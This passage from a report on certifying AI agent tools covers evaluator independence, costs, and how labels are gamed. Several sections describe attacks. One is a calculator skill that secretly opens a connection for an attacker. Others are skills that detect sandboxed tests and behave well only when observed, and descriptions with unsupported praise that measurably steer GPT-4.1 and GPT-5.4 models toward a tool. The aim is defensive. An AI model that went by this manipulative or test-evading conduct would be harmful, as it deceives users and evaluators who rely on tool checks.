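Such a rule prevents only the harm it describes. The runtime restrictions that Jin and colleagues added to Claude Code blocked several risky actions but did not reduce the overall share of successful attacks. No simple rule can establish that a summary is accurate or that the agent has chosen the right invoice, so for promises like these an issuer has to rely on tests and expert review.

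## Who evaluates, who pays and what it costs

Evidence about a tool is only as credible as whoever produced it, and someone has to pay them. These two problems are the other half of the third premise.

### Five degrees of independence

| Who checks the tool | Example | Reason to be lenient | Reason to be strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author | A publisher fills in OWASP's "risk_tier" field | Wants users | May have a reputation to lose |
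| The marketplace | Anthropic reviews a "Verified" connector | Wants a large catalogue and low review costs | Loses users if malware spreads |
| A laboratory the author pays | Common Criteria | Wants the author's next contract | Could lose its accreditation |
| A laboratory someone else pays | The pollution audits described below | Depends on what the payer wants | Gains nothing from pleasing the author |
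| A public body | FAA officials review aircraft software themselves | May face a backlog or political pressure | Has no income that depends on the result |

The order is approximate, because a marketplace with a reputation to protect may be stricter than a laboratory that depends on a few large customers.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, which could include a colleague in the same organisation. A label should therefore state who did the check, who employs them and who paid for it.

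An evaluator can be financially independent and still rely on the developer for information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A laboratory inspecting a mail connector would have the same problem, because it sees only the server the developer chooses to show it.

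### Three levels for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose a scheme that separates self-assessment from outside checks. It grades a whole agent as a bank has set it up, including its model, tools and access rights. The bank claims that the agent stays within stated limits, and the level shows how well somebody has checked this claim:

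- **Level 1, "Asserted":** a program compiles the claim from the bank's documents and settings, and a named owner signs it. Nobody runs the agent. This can already expose mistakes, such as a policy that allows the agent only to read a database when its password also lets it write.
- **Level 2, "Validated":** the bank tests the agent in its own systems, including with attempts to provoke forbidden actions.
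- **Level 3, "Verified":** a qualified outside assessor runs the same kind of tests and signs the report.

The claim has four parts: how independently the agent acts, where it works, which actions it may take and which controls restrain it. Each part gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. A bank therefore can't advertise Level 3 if an outsider has checked only one part.

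Only the tester changes between Levels 2 and 3, so comparing the bank's results with the assessor's would measure what independence adds. But if the tests don't cover some kind of failure, an outside assessor who runs them will probably miss it too. The draft also leaves the hardest questions for later, including who qualifies as an assessor and which conflicts of interest would disqualify one.

The two lower levels suit banks better than tool publishers. A bank has some reason to test its own agent honestly because it loses money if the agent misbehaves. A publisher loses little when a stranger's keys are stolen, and a malicious publisher gains from the theft. A self-test by an unknown publisher therefore provides no more assurance than the publisher's word, which is grade 0 in the illustrative two-axis scheme.

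### The conflict when the applicant pays

GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes the usual arrangement under Common Criteria, in which a vendor could choose any of ten accredited American laboratories and negotiate the price. A laboratory that often failed products would risk losing customers to the other nine. It could keep them without lying by giving vendors the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases.

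Government validators reviewed the laboratories' work, which limited how lenient a laboratory could be. But GAO found that the number of validators had fallen.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation. These precautions are sensible, but the auditor's income still depends on the company being audited, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The best evidence on alternative payment arrangements comes from factories in India.

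### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Doing the work properly cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

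Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly moved about half of 473 factories to new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
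4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at factories audited under the old rules. In 29% of those factories' audits, the auditor had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. Under the new rules, that share was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower.

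Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms.

The factories also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

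The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still skip the work. An auditor known for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned, even with repeat readings.

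In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors to factories at random across the state. Factories now pay a fixed fee, and software picks the auditor. An issuer for agent tools could likewise charge publishers a set price and assign the laboratory. Publishers would still fund the work but couldn't reward a favourable result.

### How far the result carries over

Repeat checks might work even better for skills than for factories, because a factory's emissions can change between visits, while a hash guarantees that two laboratories examine the same folder. An issuer could also send evaluators tools with planted flaws and see who reports the flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices.

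Other differences make the Gujarat result harder to apply:

- **Honest mistakes.** Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and many reported false figures anyway. An honest evaluator can still miss a flaw. Random assignment would probably not have exposed EUCLEAK, the flaw that about 80 chip evaluations missed.
- **Disagreement.** Expert reviewers often disagree about whether a skill is malicious, and it may be unclear which of them is right. Paying evaluators to match each other could just teach them to guess the popular answer, so an issuer should reserve accuracy bonuses for planted flaws and narrow factual questions.
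- **Legal force.** Gujarat can close a factory or cut off its electricity, and even so about three in ten factories in the sample submitted no report in a given year. A publisher who dislikes the assigned laboratory can move to another marketplace.
- **Time to learn the product.** Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to understand a client. For a complicated connector, the same laboratory could examine several versions before the issuer assigned a new one.

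The experiment also lasted only two years. Given longer, the auditors and the colleges that checked them might have begun to collude.

### What evaluation costs

Published prices are scarce, and many come from companies with something to sell. The fullest Common Criteria figures come from undated lecture slides, the University of Texas at Austin's *Common Criteria Evaluations*. The slides describe international recognition up to EAL4, and that arrangement ended in 2014, so the prices are probably more than a decade old. CCLab's *Common Criteria EAL4+ evaluation within 4 months* is a laboratory's advertisement. Synopsys, which sold programs for finding coding mistakes, gave a cost per line of code for aircraft software.

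| Work | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria evaluation at EAL2 | $100,000 to $170,000 | 4 to 6 months | University of Texas at Austin |
| Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4 | $300,000 to $750,000 | 1 to 2 years | University of Texas at Austin |
| Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+ | Not given | As little as 4 months | CCLab |
| DO-178 certification of 100,000 lines of code | $2.5 million to $10 million | Not given | Synopsys |
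| Automated check of one skill against its GitHub project | About $0.01 | Not given | Holzbauer and colleagues |

A Cisco manager quoted in Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) said that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months.

The DO-178 figure includes writing and reviewing requirements, designs and tests, so a large part of it pays for careful development rather than outside inspection. Synopsys added that scrutinizing the most critical code could double the cost. Hilderman (2014), in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification*, put the increase in certification costs under DO-178B, the previous edition, at 20% to 40%.

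According to industry figures compiled for Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organization, developers working under DO-178B produced 3 to 12 lines of code a day at Level A and 25 to 64 at Level D. At those rates, 1,000 lines would take 83 to 333 working days at Level A and 16 to 40 at Level D.

The automated check costs far less. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about $24 checking 3,000 skills. At just under a cent each, checking all 238,180 skills in their collection would cost about $2,300, or about $500 if the language model could reuse text it had already processed. One EAL2 evaluation costs as much as ten million of these checks. But an attacker can get past this check by building a convincing project around the skill.

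### Forty hours for every skill

Suppose an expert spent 40 hours on each skill in the same collection, far less time than a Common Criteria evaluation takes.

- 238,180 skills × 40 hours = 9,527,200 hours
- 9,527,200 hours ÷ 1,800 hours in a working year ≈ 5,300 working years

A staff of 500 would need more than ten years to examine every skill once, and many skills would change long before the staff reached them. Even at four hours per skill, the reviews would take 530 person-years.

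The cost per user also matters. At an assumed $100 an hour, a 40-hour review costs $4,000, which is four cents per user for a tool with 100,000 users but $200 per user for a tool with 20. A hobbyist who gives away an afternoon's work won't pay $4,000 to have it reviewed. If the issuer required it, most hobbyists would leave, and the certified catalogue would consist mainly of commercial tools.

An issuer therefore has to choose what to review. Reviewing only the quarter that Pandey and colleagues score as most exposed would still take about 1,300 working years. Selecting by popularity would leave far fewer to review. Of 62,219 skills on skills.sh in Holzbauer and colleagues' scanner comparison, only 755 had more than 1,000 installs, and seventeen experts could review all of those once a year.

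Popularity can't be the only test, because a little-used payroll connector could ruin the few companies that rely on it. Combining use with possible harm suggests a different arrangement for each kind of tool:

- **A hobbyist's style guide** needs only an automatic scan and a host that restricts what the agent can do.
- **A popular free tool with risky access** deserves expert review. The marketplace or host should pay, since it benefits from the tool and can spread the cost over many users.
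- **A commercial tool that handles private data or payments** also deserves expert review, and its publisher can pay through a central fund.
- **An obscure free tool with risky access** will probably find nobody to pay. The host should confine it, or ask the user before every action that can't be undone.

Evaluators can also save time by examining shared infrastructure. Hsu and colleagues propose that an outside assessor verify the platform on which a bank builds its agents. Each agent could then rely on that result and would need only a Level 1 profile of its own, most of which the platform could generate automatically. But a flaw in the platform's controls would invalidate the profiles of every agent built on it.

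### Why a publisher would apply

For vendors, evaluation is a business decision. *The Common Criteria* (Jackson, 2007) quotes Smith, a researcher who had worked on evaluations at a security company. Smith believed that evaluation made products more secure, but that "nobody benefits from the scheme" if a company decides it isn't worth the cost.

Procurement rules can create demand for certificates whether or not the certificates prevent harm. From July 2002, US policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems, with some exceptions. This gave vendors a reason to apply for evaluation, but GAO found that agencies struggled to find evaluated products that met their needs. No one had measured whether the process was effective.

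A company could likewise refuse any connector that reads customer data and is graded below 3. Bank supervisors put less pressure on banks than might be expected. Hsu and colleagues point out that US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk management.

**EU law** does not yet require certificates for ordinary agent tools. Three measures matter most:

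- *The Cybersecurity Act* is the basis for voluntary schemes such as EUCC. In its January 2026 proposal to replace the act, the European Commission described the certification framework's implementation as "stalled". According to Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps*, the European Parliament's research service thought the Commission had made a strong case for reform but found gaps in its analysis. A proposal has no effect on publishers until it becomes law.
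- *The Cyber Resilience Act* requires manufacturers to build security into software and connected devices and to fix flaws. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, so the act encourages internal testing more than outside review. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It also defines software as computer code, so a skill that consists only of written instructions may fall outside it.
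- *The new Product Liability Directive* applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so people can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal data without proving negligence. It doesn't cover a company's financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong account. A certificate would not protect a publisher from a claim, so the directive rewards having fewer defects rather than holding a label.

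Insurance could create demand for evaluations and solve part of the problem of who pays for them. An insurer has to cover the losses, so it wants an accurate evaluation and is better placed to pay for one than the tool's publisher. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. But insurers set prices from records of past losses, and few such records exist for agent tools.

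Marketplaces and hosts can act soonest. A marketplace could rank reviewed tools higher, which would appeal even to hobbyists who never sell anything. A host has more influence because it can withhold access to mail or payments until a tool passes an independent assessment, as Google does with many apps that read Gmail.

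## How labels are gamed

The fourth premise behind graded assurance is that a label stays informative even when publishers try to game it by obtaining a genuine label for a tool that lacks the quality the label stands for.

Gaming a label differs from both honest error and forgery. The EUCLEAK chips were a case of honest error, in which evaluators missed a flaw. In forgery, a publisher displays a label that the issuer never granted or that has expired. In February 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges against 12 companies that still displayed a privacy mark called Safe Harbor after failing to renew their certification, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2014). A host can stop forgery by looking up each label in the issuer's register, but a gamed label would pass that check.

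### Narrow scope: Windows 2000

In October 2002, Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement for fixing flaws. A press release of 29 October had a subheading that began "Achieves Highest Level of Security Evaluation", although Common Criteria has three higher levels.

The certificate was based on a shared set of requirements, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. According to METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a set of university course notes, the profile assumed "non-hostile and well-managed" users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security. NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) described the setting as "relatively benign", although some users were expected to try to bypass the controls. Administrators had to be honest and competent, and every machine on the network had to be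 under the same management and follow the same security rules. An office computer that exchanged data with the internet did not meet that last condition.

This is at most a mild case of gaming, because Microsoft did not hide any of this and the profile came from the US government. But buyers who saw only "EAL4" could easily think the certificate covered the way they used Windows. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) said the profile's requirements were probably not what people imagine when they think of a secure product. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation" and said the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated how effective the levels were.

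The publisher of a mail connector could ask the evaluator to assume that incoming messages contain no hostile instructions. The connector could then earn a high evidence grade without being tested against the most obvious attack. A shared profile would not prevent this if it included the same assumption. The issuer should forbid assumptions that don't hold in ordinary use, and the host should suspend a label when the user's setup violates any remaining assumption.

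### "Evaluated" but never certified

In 2008, three researchers at the University of Cambridge showed that criminals could capture card details and PINs from two payment terminals common in British shops, one made by Ingenico and the other by Dione. APACS, the British payments association, had said that the Ingenico terminal had passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

The researchers asked for the report, but APACS refused even to name the laboratory. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw British certification, then explained that the terminal was "evaluated" but not "certified". A licensed laboratory had examined it outside the official scheme, so no certification body had reviewed the work and nobody had to publish the report. (Visa had approved both terminals under a separate scheme.) GCHQ objected only to false claims of certification and let anyone use the word "evaluated", even though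 the official list of certified products was titled "List of evaluated products".

The researchers wanted certification bodies to register "Common Criteria" as a trademark and act against anyone who used it without completing the full process. An issuer for agent tools could protect its own name the same way, before publishers begin advertising tools as "tested against" its standard. Hosts should also display a label only in the issuer's exact wording.

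### Choosing the easiest evaluator

The Cambridge researchers argued that vendors choose the laboratory that charges least and evaluates their product least strictly. National agencies license the laboratories, but the researchers said these agencies appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system. GCHQ replied that certification bodies take part in every official evaluation, and that this counters any pressure on laboratories to lower their standards.

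The Ingenico case doesn't settle this because outsiders don't know which laboratory did the work or why it was chosen. The Gujarat audit experiment provides better evidence. Auditors there became more truthful under rules that included random assignment.

Shopping around for a laboratory is especially effective if a publisher can hide its failures. Suppose a bad tool has a 20% chance of passing at any one laboratory, and the laboratories make their mistakes independently. A publisher that submits it to five has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of at least one pass. With a free scanner, the publisher can keep editing a skill and rescanning it until it passes.

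The issuer should assign evaluators at random and publish every application, including withdrawn ones. It can also keep some of its own tests secret, since it can't stop tool publishers from practising on public scanners.

### Understating the danger

A skill's author can fill in the "risk_tier" field in OWASP's proposed manifest, and an attacker has an incentive to choose a low value. Liu and colleagues describe a skill named math-calculator that looked like a simple calculator. Its script also opened a connection to an attacker's server, which gave the attacker interactive access to the user's machine.

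Such omissions are common in malicious skills. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills, and OWASP reports that 73.2% of them had features hidden from the user. Hidden features appeared in all of the advanced attacks and none of the most basic ones. Honest developers can also underestimate a danger, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

The best countermeasure is to make the declaration binding. If a calculator tool declares no network access, the host gives its script none, and any hidden connection fails. An author who understates a tool's needs then loses the access required to do harm. The host should ignore the author's rating when setting the consequence class. Binding declarations are less effective for written instructions than for scripts.

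### Behaving well only under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognize an official emissions test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The pollution controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

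A malicious skill could use the same trick by checking for an empty mailbox, a new account or a missing internet connection, and behaving well if it found one. OWASP's sample code for testing skills cuts off the network, which a script can easily detect. The code also sets a variable named SANDBOX to signal that a test is under way. As printed, it does not pass the variable to the skill, but a tester who changed it to do so would make the test trivial to recognize.

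Evaluators need to test tools under conditions that resemble normal use, as a road test does for cars. They can use computers with a realistic history of files and messages, and sign up for connectors through ordinary customer accounts. They can also compare their results with logs that users agree to share. If a tool contacts an address in normal use that it never contacted in the laboratory, the label's issuer has reason to investigate, even before anyone finds what triggers the difference.

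### Why cheap labels attract the wrong applicants

A label that is easy to get appeals most to publishers who would otherwise look untrustworthy. Economists call this adverse selection. An unknown company with something to hide may gain much more from a free seal than a famous company that users already trust.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to show when a label is informative. In simpler notation, the chance that a labelled site is good is:

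P(good | label) = P(label | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(label | good) × P(good) + P(label | bad) × P(bad)]

Seeing the label should make users more confident that a site is good only if good sites are more likely to get the label than bad ones. If bad sites are more likely to get it, the label should make users more suspicious.

Edelman tested this on two privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, using about half a million of the web's most popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a security firm, had checked the sites with programs that entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. The programs also installed the software that sites offered and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on the firm's advisory board.

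| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Share untrustworthy without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The association remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type of web address. It was weaker but still present among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways.

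TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Neither claim contradicts Edelman's numbers, because TRUSTe's seal covered privacy practices, and a site could follow the rules while sending its users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman argues that users nevertheless took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general.

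The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have declined. None of its 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's ratings, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to the older membership lists, so the trend is approximate. One explanation is that users learn slowly, so a seal's early, reputable members can make it valuable to worse sites that join later.

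BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but only three of its certified sites were untrustworthy, which is too few to show that its seal did better. It had issued just 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later stopped accepting applicants.

For agent tools, a free signature or an easy scan would be just as attractive to untrustworthy publishers. Publishers can also easily use fake accounts to inflate popularity, which counts towards the trust score that Bhardwaj proposes.

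### Badges in browser-extension stores

Browser extensions resemble agent tools in that strangers write them, stores distribute them and many update automatically. Google's Chrome Web Store has two badges, according to The Verge Today. The "Featured" badge goes to extensions that have passed a manual review of their design, privacy practices and requested permissions. The other goes to established publishers who have verified their identity and followed the store's rules.

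Extensions with such badges have repeatedly turned out to be malicious:

- In 2025, Koi found eleven malicious extensions with over 1.7 million users. All had a verified badge and featured placement, according to Cyber Security News.
- A group called ShadyPanda put malware into updates of five popular extensions, many of which dated back to 2018 and had earned badges. The updates reached over 300,000 Chrome and Edge users, according to BGR's *Cyberhackers Just Turned 150 Browser Extensions Into Viruses*. PupuWeb dates the discovery of the wider campaign to 1 December 2025.
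- eWeek's *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail* describes 30 extensions that posed as AI assistants. Several had the "Featured" badge.
- ShotBird, a screenshot extension, got its "Featured" badge in January 2025 and a new owner in February 2026. It then showed users a fake Chrome update that installed malware, according to The Hacker News (2026).

These reports show that an attacker can earn a badge with a harmless version of an extension, or acquire an extension that already has one. ShotBird's original developer had offered another extension, QuickLens, for sale two days after publishing it. QuickLens also turned malicious under its new owner, but it fetched its harmful code from a server while running, so the code never appeared in the files a reviewer would read. The reports don't show whether extensions with badges are more dangerous than others, because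 nobody counted both groups as Edelman did.

The best countermeasure is to tie the label to both the tool's exact version and its owner. A sale should suspend the label even if the files stay the same, because the new owner may control servers that the tool relies on. The issuer should also keep any publisher identity mark separate from the tool's grade.

### When the agent reads the label

An agent often chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, which the publishers write. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. They added a sentence to one description, tested the tools in both orders, and counted how often the model used each tool correctly. A model could use both tools, so some figures add up to more than 100%.

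| Claim added to one description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and the agent should use it whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| Actively maintained | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| Developed by Google | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |

GPT-4.1 used a tool more often when its description made unsupported claims of a famous maker or many users. Qwen barely reacted to these claims but was just as susceptible as GPT-4.1 to direct boasting.

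More recent models have similar weaknesses. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 and 43 percentage points, respectively. A checkable specification worked no better than a single superlative. When two tools had identical descriptions, the first tool's share was about 72 points higher than the second's.

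Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the weaker tool's numerical limit was too low (for example, three recipients for an email to 120 people), praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%. Neither model made this mistake when the tool lacked a required region or language.

Labels also affect which tool a model chooses. In an exploratory test of five models, a "Sponsored" label made four of them choose the heavily advertised tool less often, by 26 to 34 percentage points. A general warning about commercial partners changed the choices of only one model. Neither study tested a certifier's badge, but a publisher who wrote "independently certified at grade 4" in a tool's description would probably get the tool used somewhat more, and the model could not check the claim from the text alone.

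A label should reach the model only from a signed registry, after the host has checked that the label matches the tool's files. However, Metere argues that a host should not infer trust from a signature or from the registry a tool comes from. For example, *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) describes a security framework for agents in web browsers that blocks tools without a valid origin but still gives a valid credential to a malicious tool that registers successfully.

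An issuer's signature would stop publishers from inventing labels, but the host would still have to judge how strong the evidence behind a label is. A single registry would be an attractive target for attackers, so hosts should be able to accept labels from several issuers.

It would be safer still for the host to remove tools below the minimum evidence grade before the model sees the list, so that the model doesn't have to weigh labels at all. Wang recommends showing the remaining tools' limits in separate fields, hiding sales language and randomizing the order. On tasks with numerical limits, the fields raised nano's share of correct choices from 49% to 88%. The registry would have to verify these fields, or publishers would exaggerate there instead. Publishers can still claim any certificate in the instructions the agent reads when it loads a skill, so such claims should never change what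 the host permits.

### Keeping a label informative

A label should cost a dishonest publisher more than an honest one. A refundable deposit achieves this better than a high fee alone, if the publisher loses the deposit only when the issuer proves deliberate harm. A thief who expects a large profit can pay a high fee more easily than a hobbyist can. If an attacker expects to steal $5,000 and has a 50% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit must exceed $10,000 to make the attack unprofitable. Few hobbyists could afford that, but a marketplace could guarantee the deposit for publishers it knows well.

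Random re-checks make it riskier for a developer to make a tool malicious after certification. If the issuer re-examines 10% of tools each month, a tool has a 53% chance of going unexamined for six months, so the tools that could do the most harm need more frequent checks. Re-checks also work only if the issuer does them. TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised between 2006 and 2013, according to the FTC (2015). TRUSTe replied that this was less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

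Published revocations let outsiders judge whether the issuer enforces its rules. Edelman cites only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. Of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none led TRUSTe to require any change from a member. A low number of revocations could mean that members behave well, so the issuer should also publish how many tools it re-checked and how many complaints it received. The record of a revocation should remain visible if the publisher returns. The Hacker News reports that three popular extensions were removed from Chrome's store for collecting users' conversations with chatbots, then were available again after their developer uploaded harmless versions.

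Penalties have to apply to careless issuers as well as to dishonest publishers. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each review it skipped. Consumer groups called this far too low to deter future violations, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the payment was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from those reviews. But a company that keeps part of the money it gained by breaking its promise may still profit.

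The Cambridge researchers proposed that certification bodies pay anyone who finds a flaw in a certified product that the public has to rely on, at $10,000 per flaw for EAL3 and $100,000 for EAL4. Certification bodies would then lose money if they licensed careless laboratories. An issuer for agent tools could offer smaller rewards that rise with the evidence grade. It can't easily fine an anonymous publisher, so it should reserve the higher grades for publishers who identify themselves or leave a deposit.
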